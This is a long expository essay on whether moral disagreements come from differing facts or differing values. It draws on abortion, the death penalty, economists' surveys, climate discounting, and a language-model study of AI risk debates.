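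Steven Jacobs, then a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, hoped that biologists could provide common ground. He sent a survey to more than 60,000 of them, and about 95 per cent of the roughly 5,500 who replied endorsed the view that a human's life begins at fertilisation. The philosopher of biology Sahotra Sarkar complained that fewer than one in ten had replied and that those who did were self-selected, so the percentage may not hold for biologists generally.

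Even a perfect sample would not have settled the moral question. Jacobs asked when a human organism begins, which is a different question from when someone with full moral standing begins. His respondents illustrate this, since he reported that 85 per cent of them were pro-choice. If the two percentages cover the same people, at least 80 per cent of the sample both placed the beginning of a human life at fertilisation and supported abortion rights. Jacobs's result does matter to someone who supports abortion only because they mistakenly think an embryo is not yet a living human organism.

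Believers have also disagreed about when an embryo receives a soul. Aquinas, following Aristotle, thought that it receives a rational soul only once its body has developed far enough, so on his view an early abortion was a sin but not the killing of a person. In 1974 the Catholic Church's doctrinal office expressly left the moment of ensoulment open, but it still condemned abortion because it held that even risking killing a person is gravely wrong.

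A proof that every fetus has a soul would not end the dispute over abortion. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson granted for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person. She then imagined someone who is kidnapped and wakes up connected to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use that person's kidneys for nine months. Thomson thought it would be kind to stay connected but that the violinist had no right to the use of the kidneys. Critics answer that most pregnant women, unlike the kidnapped person, took a known risk of pregnancy, or that a mother owes her child more than she owes a stranger. Thomson and these critics disagree about what one person may demand of another's body, which is a question of value.

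### Assisted dying and deserved punishment

Opponents of assisted dying often appeal to the sanctity of life, the idea that it is wrong to end an innocent human life on purpose, even if the person is suffering and asks to die. Many believers derive this from the claim that life belongs to God. Aquinas argued that life is God's gift and that only God may decide when it ends. If so, the patient has no authority to consent to being killed. Someone who reasons this way can agree with the patient about the pain, the prognosis and the wish to die, and still oppose assisted dying.

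An atheist can also hold that human life is sacred, and then the premise is evaluative. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that nearly everyone thinks so in some sense, but that people disagree about what respect for life requires. One person thinks that a doctor who helps a patient die insults the value of the patient's life, while another thinks that months of unwanted sedation would insult it more. Someone who appeals to the "sanctity of life" may therefore have either a metaphysical premise or a value in mind, and it helps to ask whether they would change their mind if they lost their faith. Some opponents instead fear that legal assisted dying will put pressure on disabled people, a prediction that evidence can test.

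Disputes about punishment can depend on whether people have free will. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, apart from any good the punishment does. Many people think this makes sense only if the offender could have acted otherwise. Observation can help settle how much to blame a particular offender. In a case from Virginia, doctors found a large brain tumour in a teacher who had developed a sexual interest in children. The interest disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour and came back when it regrew. Most people blame him less when they learn this. But if every decision has causes that reach back before the person's birth, then every offence has a causal explanation, and no brain scan can show whether that is enough to excuse the offender. Philosophers who agree on the neuroscience still disagree about this. And a person who thinks suffering is never good in itself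 will reject retribution even if free will exists.

### Beyond observation without being basic

A moral dispute that no evidence could settle can still rest on a non-moral question rather than on values. Whether the husband's spirit exists is a non-moral question, so a disagreement that rests only on it is not basic. Nobody can tell people in Bhubaneswar and Chicago the answer, but if they all knew it, much of their disagreement about the widow might disappear.

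In an example with invented numbers, C and D both give a weight of 100 to the wrong of killing a being with a soul, and 20 to the wrong of making a woman continue a pregnancy. Each therefore condemns an abortion if they think the probability that the embryo has a soul is above 20/100, or 0.2. C puts the probability at 0.5 and condemns the abortion, while D puts it at 0.05 and permits it. An ultrasound would not resolve their disagreement, but they would agree if they both learned whether the embryo has a soul, because they have the same values.

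Now suppose that F gives the wrong to the woman a weight of 120, and so permits the abortion even if the embryo certainly has a soul. If the embryo does have a soul, F's disagreement with C is basic. If it doesn't, all three would permit the abortion once they knew that, so the disagreement isn't basic. Nobody can tell whether it is basic without knowing whether embryos have souls, which nobody does.

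Smyth (2021) observes that virtually every prominent moral realist who has written about disagreement attributes much of it to different conceptions of non-moral reality, which he calls the "non-moral ignorance" explanation. This explanation can be correct for disputes about souls and spirits, but it gives much less reason for optimism about reaching agreement there than in disputes about injury rates. Even if people would agree if they knew everything, realists may have no way to bring that agreement about.

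Some metaphysical questions may also have no answer. Perhaps no fact determines whether an embryo that later splits into twins was one individual or two. People with identical values and complete information might still disagree about that. And some claims that sound metaphysical may actually be moral judgments. A speaker who calls the embryo a person may mean only that it is wrong to kill it. We can often tell whether a speaker means more than that by asking what else they think follows from the claim. For example, someone who believes that embryos have immortal souls should care what happens to the souls of the very many embryos that die naturally in the first weeks.

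### Religious premises that evidence can reach

Many religious premises are ordinary claims about the past, texts or society. Medieval popes supported their claim to rule western lands with a document in which the emperor Constantine supposedly granted them. In 1440, Lorenzo Valla showed that its Latin belonged to a later age. Defenders of American slavery cited Noah's curse in Genesis, but the curse falls on Canaan and the passage does not mention skin colour. Some churches refuse to ordain women partly because the first letter to Timothy, which is attributed to Paul, forbids a woman to teach. Most critical scholars think someone else wrote the letter after Paul's death.

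Religious opponents of same-sex marriage have sometimes predicted that it would weaken marriage in general. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reviewed the studies in 2024 and found no sign of this in the United States. This gives people who opposed same-sex marriage because of the prediction reason to reconsider, but those who believe that God defined marriage lose only a supporting argument. Similarly, a believer can accept that Paul didn't write the letters to Timothy and still hold that God inspired whoever did. Evidence can help show who wrote a text, but not whether God inspired it, whether there is an afterlife or a soul, or what God commands.

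Believers usually think they have grounds for these premises. The First Vatican Council declared in 1870 that Catholics accept revelation on God's authority, and that miracles and prophecies are outward signs that the revelation is real. Muslim scholars judge a reported saying of Muhammad partly by checking whether each person who passed it down was honest and could have met the next. Hindu thinkers of the Mimamsa school argued that the Vedas have no author and so are free of the mistakes and lies that authors introduce. The Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga holds that belief in God may need no argument. He argues that if God made people with a natural sense of the divine, they can trust it much as they trust their memory.

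On these accounts, tradition is a form of testimony, and everyone relies on testimony, even for their own date of birth. But traditions contradict one another, and the followers of each have their own reasons for trusting its witnesses. Plantinga replies that philosophers also face equally intelligent opponents and don't have to give up their views. That is a reasonable defence of a believer's right to go on believing, but it gives an outsider little reason to start, so two people who each follow their own tradition carefully can remain as far apart as C and D.

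### What a perfect forecaster could add

A forecaster who knew every observable consequence of every choice and policy could say how many women would die or be injured under each abortion law, how many would later regret their choice, and which policies would most reduce unwanted pregnancies. C and D might both support those policies. She could also tell a court which offenders would reoffend, and a legislature whether disabled patients would come under pressure to die.

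She could even help with the widow. The argument about harm is that eating fish increases desire, desire leads to sex, and sex offends the spirit. She can observe every step except the last. If she found that widows who eat fish are as chaste as widows who don't, the argument would fail even for people who are certain that the spirit exists. Some of them might then let the widow eat fish. If the others still condemned the widow, that would be good evidence for Shweder's view that the prohibition was never only about harm.

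If a legislator asked how many people would be killed under a new abortion law, a forecaster who could predict the exact number of abortions would still need to know whether the legislator counted fetuses as people.

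## Surveys that measure beliefs and values separately

When economists argue about a minimum wage, the factual question is something like how many jobs it would eliminate, which researchers can at least estimate. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that most disagreement about economic policy comes from different predictions about what policies will do. A survey can test this by asking the same people what they expect a policy to do, what they care about, and whether they favour it.

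### Economists on their own subject

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, surveyed specialists in labour economics and public economics at 40 leading American universities. They received replies from 65 labour economists (a response rate of 39 per cent) and 69 public economists (66 per cent). Each economist rated several policies in their own field from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor" and gave best estimates of relevant parameters, such as how much teenage employment falls when the minimum wage rises by 10 per cent. The economists also answered four questions about values: whether to redistribute more income, whether to do so if it did not reduce efficiency, how to weigh efficiency against equity, and how to divide responsibility between society and the individual.

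The economists disagreed about policy almost as much as if they had marked the scale at random. At least three-quarters of them took the same side on only one of 13 proposals, a higher petrol tax.

To see where the disagreement came from, Fuchs and colleagues combined the four value answers into one left–right score. For each policy, they then fitted three equations to predict economists' positions from their estimates alone, their value scores alone, and both together. The table shows the share of the variation in positions that each equation accounted for on six of the policies.

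| Policy | Estimates only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 3% | 51% | 51% |
| Raise welfare benefits (labour economists) | 4% | 47% | 51% |
| End affirmative action | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 18% | 19% | 31% |
| Fund schools from state taxes | 24% | 11% | 27% |
| Require individual savings accounts | 9% | 2% | 10% |

Values alone predicted better than estimates alone on nine of the 13 policies. Averaged over all 13, values accounted for 26 per cent of the variation, estimates for 10 per cent, and the two together for 33 per cent. So about two-thirds of the disagreement came from something the survey did not capture. On affirmative action, the separate figures add up to 48 per cent but the joint figure is 36, so 12 points could be attributed to either values or estimates, much as in the school board's vote.

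The minimum wage result is the most surprising. Economists who expected large job losses were no more likely to oppose an increase than those who expected none. Robert Whaples found such a link in 1996, but he did not control for values. Estimates mattered more for school funding, where economists who thought state funding would raise test scores tended to support it.

These figures may understate the role of facts. The value score adds up four closely related answers, so an error in one has little effect, while most factual parameters were each measured by a single rough guess. Even the question about the share of wealth held by the richest 1 per cent, which the researchers had thought simple, was ambiguous because respondents could include pensions or leave them out. An economist may also oppose a minimum wage because of its effect on prices or working hours, which the researchers did not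 ask about.

The value questions were not purely about values either. When the survey told economists to assume that redistribution did not reduce efficiency, average support for it rose by 12 points out of 100 among labour economists and 16 among public economists. Their answers without that assumption must therefore have depended partly on how much they thought redistribution reduces efficiency. "More redistribution" is also close to being a policy itself, so someone who favours both it and higher welfare benefits has, to some extent, answered the same question twice. Fuchs and colleagues responded to this objection by pointing out that answers to the value questions were much more closely correlated with each other than answers about different policies were, but they admitted that they could not devise a test to settle it.

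Friedman's claim still looks wrong for these economists. If their disagreement came mainly from different predictions, even noisy estimates should have explained more than 3 per cent of their disagreement over the minimum wage.

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found much more agreement. They analysed responses to 80 statements that the University of Chicago's business school had put to a panel of distinguished economists from seven top departments. Only 6 per cent of responses went against the consensus, and on 32 statements nobody dissented. On statements with a large academic literature, panel members were 8 percentage points less likely to reject the consensus and 25 points less likely to be uncertain than on statements without one. Gordon and Dahl found no sign of rival camps by university, age or sex.

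Some of this agreement comes from how they counted it. They counted a statement as a consensus even if some members disagreed with it and the rest were uncertain. Under a stricter rule, which requires everyone to give the same one of three answers, 30 per cent of responses differed from the most common answer. Panel members could also suggest better wording in advance, which removes disagreements caused by vagueness.

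The bigger difference is in the questions. Gordon and Dahl's panel typically judged claims about effects, such as whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports. Fuchs and colleagues asked whether the government should do something. Two economists can agree that a higher minimum wage would cost few jobs and still disagree about whether to raise it. Fuchs had earlier asked 50 health economists both kinds of question. On a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split), their disagreement averaged 0.52 on what determines health and health spending, and 0.77 on policy.

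### What the future is worth

Climate economists calculate the social discount rate with a formula that separates facts from values more cleanly than most. The rate is the percentage by which a planner marks down future costs and benefits for each year of delay. A loss of £1 million in a hundred years counts as about £249,000 today at a rate of 1.4 per cent, and as about £4,700 at 5.5 per cent.

The simplest version of the formula, the Ramsey rule, is:

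discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the expected growth in consumption per head, which is a forecast. The term δ is pure time preference, which is a value. It is the discount on people's welfare just because it comes later. The term η describes how quickly an extra pound loses importance as people get richer. It is mostly a value, though some economists try to infer it from behaviour.

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a discount rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 per cent and recommended drastic early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, who favoured a slower start, used roughly 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5 per cent. Stern's rate would have risen to 2.1 per cent if he had adopted only Nordhaus's growth forecast, and to 4.1 per cent if he had adopted only Nordhaus's δ and η. The gap between them is between 17 and 34 per cent factual, depending on whether growth or δ and η are changed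 first, and mostly evaluative either way. Nordhaus might object to calling it mostly evaluative, since he chose his figures to match the returns people actually get on investments. He and Stern also disagreed about whether markets should guide the choice of a discount rate.

Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje, in *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), asked more than 200 experts about each component of the discount rate separately. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, but the average was 1.1 per cent because some experts gave much higher figures. The discount rates they recommended ranged from 0 to 10 per cent, but the median was 2 per cent, and more than three-quarters said they could accept that figure. Most experts recommended a rate different from the one the Ramsey rule gives when applied to their own answers, so they must have considered other things,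 such as uncertainty about growth. That makes it hard to say how much of the remaining disagreement came from any one component.

Nesje and the same colleagues then put the questions to philosophers and reported the results in a 2023 article, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. Someone who compared only the two groups' recommendations would have missed their disagreement about values.

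### Reasons that do not carry the verdict

Researchers can separate people's beliefs from their values by asking what would change their minds. In *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment* (1983), Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross reported a survey of about 500 Californians. Supporters of the death penalty commonly said that it deterred murder, but most said they would still support it if it deterred no better than life imprisonment. Most opponents said they would still oppose it even if it did deter murder. Respondents knew little about how the penalty worked in practice, and they tended to endorse almost every argument for their side, even when the arguments had little to do with each other.

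This suggests that deterrence was not what most supporters' verdicts depended on. However, people are not very good at predicting how they would react to evidence that they don't expect to see. (Researchers have since tested Justice Thurgood Marshall's claim that informed citizens would reject the death penalty by actually giving people the facts.)

A protected value is one that a person says must not be traded against other values, whatever the consequences. If people mean this literally, no fact about consequences could change their verdict. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) looked for such values in American attitudes to genetically modified food. In their survey, 64 per cent of people opposed it, and 71 per cent of them (45 per cent of the whole sample) said it should be banned no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks. These absolute opponents also felt more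 disgust than others when they imagined people eating the food.

It is doubtful that nearly half of Americans hold an absolute moral principle against genetically modified crops. Edward Royzman and colleagues replied that someone may tick a box opposing modified food "no matter how small the risks" without accepting that the risks could be small. A person who is sure that the food is dangerous may still be thinking about the risks when answering, in which case the survey records a factual belief as a value.

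In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner challenged people who claimed a protected value to think of cases in which the benefits would justify breaking it. Many found one and withdrew the claim that the value was absolute. People were also willing to accept a small harm to a protected value, or a small chance of one, for a large enough gain elsewhere. Someone who says that nobody should ever cut down an ancient tree may admit, when asked, that firefighters could cut one down to save a village.

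Many people who say "whatever the consequences" seem to mean only the consequences they are likely to meet. Facts could therefore affect their judgments more than their first answers implied, but often not much more. Someone who would allow a genetically modified crop to end a famine can still oppose one that makes maize slightly cheaper, and would be right to think that the exception for famine has little bearing on that case.

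### Who counts as vulnerable

Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory holds that American liberals and conservatives have different values, and that conservatives care about loyalty, authority and purity in a way that liberals mostly don't. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) reject this in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*. From twelve studies, they conclude that everyone condemns acts that seem to harm a vulnerable victim, but that the two sides differ in their assumptions of vulnerability, or who and what they assume is especially open to harm.

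Participants rate how far they agree that, for example, state troopers are "especially vulnerable" to harm, mistreatment and victimisation. They then judge stories, such as one in which students burn an American flag. Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues' *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, an earlier version of the paper, gives results for 400 people and six stories. Political orientation alone accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in verdicts on three stories chosen to trouble liberals, and 21 per cent on three chosen to trouble conservatives. Adding the vulnerability ratings raised these figures by 11 and 10 percentage points. It also weakened the link between politics and verdicts by somewhat more than a third for the first set and a third for the second, so most of the link remained.

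*New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people at both political extremes ranked immigrants and transgender people as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives, though liberals saw a much wider gap in vulnerability.

Womick and colleagues classify these assumptions as informational assumptions, Turiel's term for the factual beliefs people bring to a moral question. If that classification is right, much of America's political disagreement is factual. A co-author, Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, draws that conclusion in the University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026), saying that people's underlying values "aren't that different to begin with".

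One check is whether two people who knew exactly who gets hurt, how often and how badly would still give different ratings. For police officers, some of the difference would probably disappear, because a conservative and a liberal may have very different ideas of how often people attack the police, and official figures could correct them both. But "mistreatment" and "victimisation" are thick words that, like "cruel", both describe and judge. Someone who thinks it fair to detain people who cross the border illegally can know every detail of the detention centres and still deny that the detainees are victims. That person's rating follows from their moral verdict, so the rating can hardly explain the verdict.

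Attitudes toward the flag and the Bible come close to a controlled test of whether people's values differ when they agree on the facts, because everyone knows what happens to cloth when it burns. In a study of 396 people, conservatives rated these two objects as more vulnerable than liberals did. Womick and colleagues suggest that conservatives see them as partly alive, and cite a federal law that calls the flag "a living thing". The data only weakly support this. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the aliveness of the flag and the Bible at 1.40 on average, compared with 1.06 for a frying pan and a block of concrete and 4.86 for young children. Perceived aliveness accounted for only about a quarter of the statistical link between conservatism and the vulnerability ratings (0.07 out of 0.26). The rest seems to reflect reverence more than a belief about the physical objects.

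An experiment with 506 people shows that thinking about someone's vulnerability can change a moral judgment. Participants read about a rich executive who refused to give money to a homeless man. Dolan reports that those who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less harshly, while those who wrote about the homeless man's vulnerability judged it more harshly. The researchers gave neither group any new facts about either man. Like the exercise that led Yasawans to think about intentions, the writing task may have changed what people paid attention to or whom they felt for.

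An assumption about who or what is vulnerable can be factual (how often people attack the police), metaphysical (whether sins wound God), or evaluative (whether a flag deserves protection). A single rating cannot distinguish these. Womick and colleagues have good evidence that liberals and conservatives both care about victims, but this doesn't establish that their values are much the same, because deciding who counts as a victim is partly a question of value.

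### Sorting arguments by machine

Surveys depend on the questions researchers think to ask. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, instead analysed what people had said unprompted about the risks of artificial intelligence. They applied language models to interviews from 491 episodes of computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast, recorded between 2018 and 2026. Two models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third compared the results and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a current or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation.

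The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for points of conflict. A conflict counted as a root divergence if it would remain after the others were resolved. Evaluative disagreements made up 11.1 per cent of root divergences on whether AI threatens human existence. Causal claims made up 40.1 per cent, forecasts 25.7 per cent and present or past facts 19 per cent, so about 85 per cent concerned factual premises in the broad sense. The evaluative share was 6.7 per cent on jobs.

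The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are typical of the first debate. Both think human extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually, with good systems protecting people from bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be irreversible.

People disagreed about AI companions in a different way. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, argued that they reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements, but he thought contact with real people was better in itself. In this debate as a whole, 33.4 per cent of divergences were evaluative. However, evaluations were also more common among both sides' premises, at 25.6 per cent, and with only 65 arguments the difference between the two percentages could easily be chance.

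One host, who likes to talk about science and technology, chose the guests, so they are not a representative sample of the public, or even of experts. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that this favours factual and causal arguments.

A harder problem is that people often leave their values unstated. The researchers counted 42.5 per cent of evaluative premises as implicit, and the models had to infer these from what would make the argument coherent. Suppose a guest says that companies should build powerful AI quickly because it will cure diseases. The missing premise might be that curing diseases is good, or it might be that cures for people alive now justify some risk to everyone who comes later. Many people would deny the second premise, but a model that supplies the first, which nobody denies, will find no conflict of values. Similarly, a guest who thinks that a catastrophe is practically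 impossible has no reason to say how large a risk he would accept. If he changed his forecast, an existing disagreement about values might become visible.

Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. That is reassuring about what the models took from the interviews, but less so about premises that no guest stated. Koçak and colleagues also cite a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months and traced their disagreement about AI risk mainly to forecasts and causal models. That is better support, because unstated values are more likely to come out over months of argument. Still, 11.1 per cent is a share of the conflicts, and a single conflict about values can decide a verdict.

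### What an informed public would want

Political scientists have tried to estimate how opinion would change if everyone knew more. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), Scott Althaus used American election surveys that contained both opinion questions and a short test of political knowledge. He estimated how opinions varied with knowledge among people of the same age, sex, income, education, religion and other characteristics, allowing the effect of knowledge to differ between these groups. He then predicted how each person would answer the opinion questions if they had a top score on the test. For example, he assigned a poor woman with a low score roughly the opinions of well-informed women in similar circumstances.

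The simulated public differed from the real one by about 7 percentage points on a typical question, enough to reverse some majorities. It was more liberal on issues like abortion and more sceptical of government intervention in the economy. The method holds constant many of the circumstances that shape people's interests and values, so Althaus attributed the remaining difference to information.

Martin Gilens pointed out in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) that general knowledge is a poor measure of whether people know the facts relevant to a particular issue. Someone can name the Chief Justice and still believe that foreign aid takes a large part of the federal budget. Gilens found that specific facts affected opinions even among people who scored well on general knowledge. The usual simulation, which relies on general knowledge, may therefore miss much of the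 effect of information on opinions.

The simulation may also overstate or invent effects of information, because well-informed people differ from others in ways that no survey measures. Suppose half the public is curious by temperament, and 70 per cent of curious people and 30 per cent of the others support some reform, however much they know. Overall support is 50 per cent. If 80 per cent of the curious and 20 per cent of the others are well informed, support among the well informed will be 62 per cent (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30). A simulation that didn't account for temperament would predict a 12-point rise in support if everyone were informed, although informing them would change nobody's mind.

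Controlling for education and income helps only to the extent that they track curiosity. The causation may also run from opinions to knowledge, since people who care about a cause read about it. People who follow politics closely also learn what their party's leaders think, and may adopt those positions along with the facts. Matthew Levendusky argued in 2011 that methods that better account for differences between informed and uninformed people find much smaller effects of information. Gilens avoided the problem in part of his study by randomly choosing which respondents to tell that crime had fallen, or how little of the budget goes to foreign aid. Those told about crime were less supportive of building prisons, and those told about the budget were less supportive of cutting aid. Because they were chosen at random, temperament could not explain the difference.

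## Experiments that change people's factual beliefs

Researchers who study moral verdicts need random assignment as much as Gilens did, because people often fit their factual beliefs to a verdict they have already reached. In an experiment described in UC Irvine's *Our assessment of parents is more informed by moral judgment than actual risks* (2016), Ashley Thomas, Barbara Sarnecka and Kyle Stanford asked 1,500 people about parents who had left a child alone. Participants thought the child was in more danger when they disapproved of the parent's reason for leaving. An analyst who saw only the correlation between fear for the child and condemnation of the parent might wrongly conclude that the fear caused the condemnation.

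An experimenter avoids this mistake by giving a fact to randomly chosen participants and comparing them with the rest. The comparison matters because moral judgments change even when nobody supplies a reason. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, people who had changed their verdict on a dilemma between the first two sittings were more likely than others to change it again at the third. Only a few of the changes came from people who said they had thought more about the case or discussed it.

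The experimenter then checks whether the belief changed and whether the verdict changed with it. Suppose people think on average that immigrants make up 30 per cent of the population, the true figure is 14, and reading it lowers the average guess to 22. If support for cutting immigration falls from 50 to 49 per cent, an 8-point correction in belief has lowered support by 1 point. At that rate, correcting the full 16-point error would lower support by 2 points. This calculation assumes that the figure affects support only by changing the belief, which would be false if reading about immigration also reminded people that they are worried about it.

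### Judging an act on different assumptions

The simplest method is to ask people to suppose that the facts are different. In a 1991 study, Cecilia Wainryb asked young people about acts such as a father spanking a child who keeps misbehaving. Those who accepted the spanking tended to believe it helps a child learn, and those who condemned it tended to doubt this. When Wainryb asked them to assume the opposite, most reversed their verdicts. Also in 1991, Turiel, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Wainryb reported that students who agreed about killing and rape often disagreed about abortion and homosexuality, and that their verdicts on these two issues correlated with their assumptions about matters such as when life begins.

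This is good evidence that verdicts on spanking depend on a factual premise. The same method can also produce the opposite result. When Ellsworth and Ross asked supporters of the death penalty to suppose that it did not deter murder, most still supported it. But supposing something during an interview is much easier than coming to believe it. A parent who says "if spanking didn't work, it would be wrong" may never accept that it doesn't work. Scott (2020) found that parents who favoured spanking were more likely to pick search terms about its benefits, and so to reach websites that defended it.

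People can also use imagined facts to excuse an act. *Imaginative Thought*, a 2026 review, discusses an airline passenger who refuses to sit next to a Muslim man. Most people condemn this, but they condemn it less after imagining circumstances that would have made it acceptable, such as the Muslim man having been rude. They can do this without giving up their principle against discrimination, even though they have learned nothing new about what happened.

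### Justice Marshall's claim about the death penalty

In *Furman v. Georgia*, the 1972 case in which the Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it, Justice Thurgood Marshall dismissed polls that showed public support for executions. He thought that Americans knew little about the penalty and that most would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable" if they learned that it did not deter murder and that courts sometimes condemned innocent people. He expected only a minority to support it anyway because they wanted retribution for its own sake. Charles Thomas's *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty* likewise traced public support to two beliefs, that some crimes deserve death whatever else an execution achieves and that executions deter. The first is a value and the second is a factual claim, so Marshall was in effect assuming that the factual claim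 mattered more.

In the best-known test, *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment* (1976), Vidmar and Sarat gave residents of one town essays of about 1,500 words. One essay reviewed evidence that executions do not deter murder, and the other described racial bias in sentencing and how the methods of execution work. *The Effect of Biased Information on the Malleability of Death Penalty Opinion* (Kennedy-Kollar, 2008) reports that support for the death penalty fell significantly, but not enough to produce a majority against it. *Why Do You Think They Call It CAPITAL Punishment?* (Simon, 2002) calls this "at best partial support" for Marshall's hypothesis. The evidence on deterrence moved only people whose support was already weak. The evidence on unfairness persuaded readers that the penalty was less fair, but their general support for it remained.

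Marshall himself cited the study in his 1976 dissent in *Gregg v Georgia*, the case that brought the death penalty back. He wrote that the study had confirmed that the public knew little and that informed opinion would be different, which is a weaker claim than the one he had made in 1972. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) write in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that the hypothesis "has been confirmed", citing only this study.

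Later results are mixed. Vidmar and Dittenhoffer (1981), in *Informed Public Opinion and Death Penalty Attitudes*, had Canadian students read about capital punishment for two weeks and discuss it. Opposition rose from 7 students (about 33 per cent) to 15 (71 per cent), while a comparison group moved slightly towards support. But only 21 students did the reading, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Kennedy-Kollar suspects that the material mostly persuaded undecided students, but only four students were undecided, so at least four of the ten supporters must also have come to oppose the death penalty.

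Robert Bohm tested the claim on students who took his month-long course on the death penalty at a university in Alabama. In 1987, support fell from 82 to 56 per cent. In 1988, he asked students to state their opinions publicly, and support fell only from 62 to 57 per cent, about as much as in a class on another subject. Bohm suggested that students who had taken a public position were reluctant to back down. Support did not fall significantly in a 1994 course in North Carolina, but students became more willing to accept life imprisonment without parole as an alternative.

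Bohm and Vogel (2004), in *More than ten years after*, found that students' support for the death penalty returned to its original level within two or three years of the 1987 course, then rose slightly. Their factual beliefs also reverted. After the course, more of them agreed that the quality of a defendant's lawyer affects whether he is sentenced to death, but that share later fell back to its original level. The rebound in support may therefore not count against Marshall's claim, which was about people who know the facts, because by then these former students may no longer have believed them.

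Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991), in *Knowledge and death penalty opinion*, separated students by how strongly they believed in retribution. Kennedy-Kollar reports that 81 per cent of the strong believers supported the death penalty before the course and 80 per cent after it. Among the others, support fell from 23 to 7 per cent, a net loss of about seven in ten supporters. We would expect this contrast if facts about deterrence and bias matter only to people whose view of the death penalty depends on them. Marshall had predicted the contrast but underestimated how many Americans were retributivists.

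Even retributivists' support for the death penalty may depend on some facts. Someone who thinks murderers deserve to die has a strong reason, by their own values, to worry about executing innocent people. In *Executing the Innocent*, information about wrongful convictions reduced support at every level, from the strongest supporters to the weakest, although many participants were probably retributivists. The researchers presented this as a reason for more rigorous tests.

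Vidmar and his co-authors gave people material that favoured abolition, while the courses in Alabama and North Carolina covered arguments on both sides. Kennedy-Kollar objected that researchers had only asked whether information would turn supporters into opponents, even though accurate facts support both sides. She gave 187 criminal justice students in New York a lecture either for the death penalty or against it. Supporters' views did not change after either lecture, but opponents became less opposed after both. A lecture against executions is unlikely to have argued anyone into supporting them, so something else probably changed the opponents' answers. The study had no group that heard no lecture, so we can't tell what it was.

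It is also unclear what an informed citizen should believe about deterrence. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty lowers the murder rate, raises it or has no effect on it. Experimenters therefore could not have told people the true effect, which a fully informed public in Marshall's sense would need to know.

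"Confirmed" is therefore a fair description of Marshall's claim that the public knows little about the death penalty, which *The impact of information* also accepts. It is roughly fair for his exception about retribution, but not for his main claim that most people would turn against the death penalty if they knew more. Although information has often reduced support, at least for a while, most tests have not produced a majority against the penalty.

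### Beliefs that move and attitudes that don't

Political scientists and economists have since run many larger randomized experiments on other topics. They often find that a correction changes a factual belief much more than it changes the attitude the belief was supposed to support.

Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin (2019) told Americans what share of the population was born abroad, which most people greatly overestimate. In seven experiments over 11 years, this information lowered people's estimates but barely changed their views on immigration. They suggested that disliking immigration may lead people to overestimate the number of immigrants, much as the participants in the Irvine experiment overestimated danger.

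Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva (2015) gave Americans information about income inequality that they could tailor to their own household. The information greatly increased concern about inequality but only slightly increased support for taxing the rich or helping the poor. The researchers attributed this gap partly to low trust in government, since people who think inequality is a serious problem may still expect politicians to waste the money. A later OECD review by Emanuele Ciani and colleagues (2021) combined 84 such treatments and also found sizeable effects on concern but small effects on demand for redistribution.

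Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks of Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign. He had suggested that crime was rising sharply, when it had fallen over the long term. Reading a correction made people's beliefs about crime more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but it did not change how favourably they viewed him. (Some people do resist unwelcome facts, but these supporters mostly accepted them.)

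Support for a candidate is a poor test of whether facts matter, though. A voter who learns that Trump was wrong about crime may still prefer his judges and tax policy, and may assume that all politicians exaggerate. That voter's values don't require a change of vote. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that a voter's choice does not depend on one statistic.

Giving people facts can also have unintended effects. During the 2017 French presidential election, Oscar Barrera and colleagues showed one group of voters misleading claims by Marine Le Pen about refugees, a second group the official figures, and a third group both. The figures improved people's knowledge but did not reduce support for Le Pen, even among those who never saw her claims. The researchers thought that reading anything about refugees had made immigration seem more important, which helped the candidate who talked about it most.

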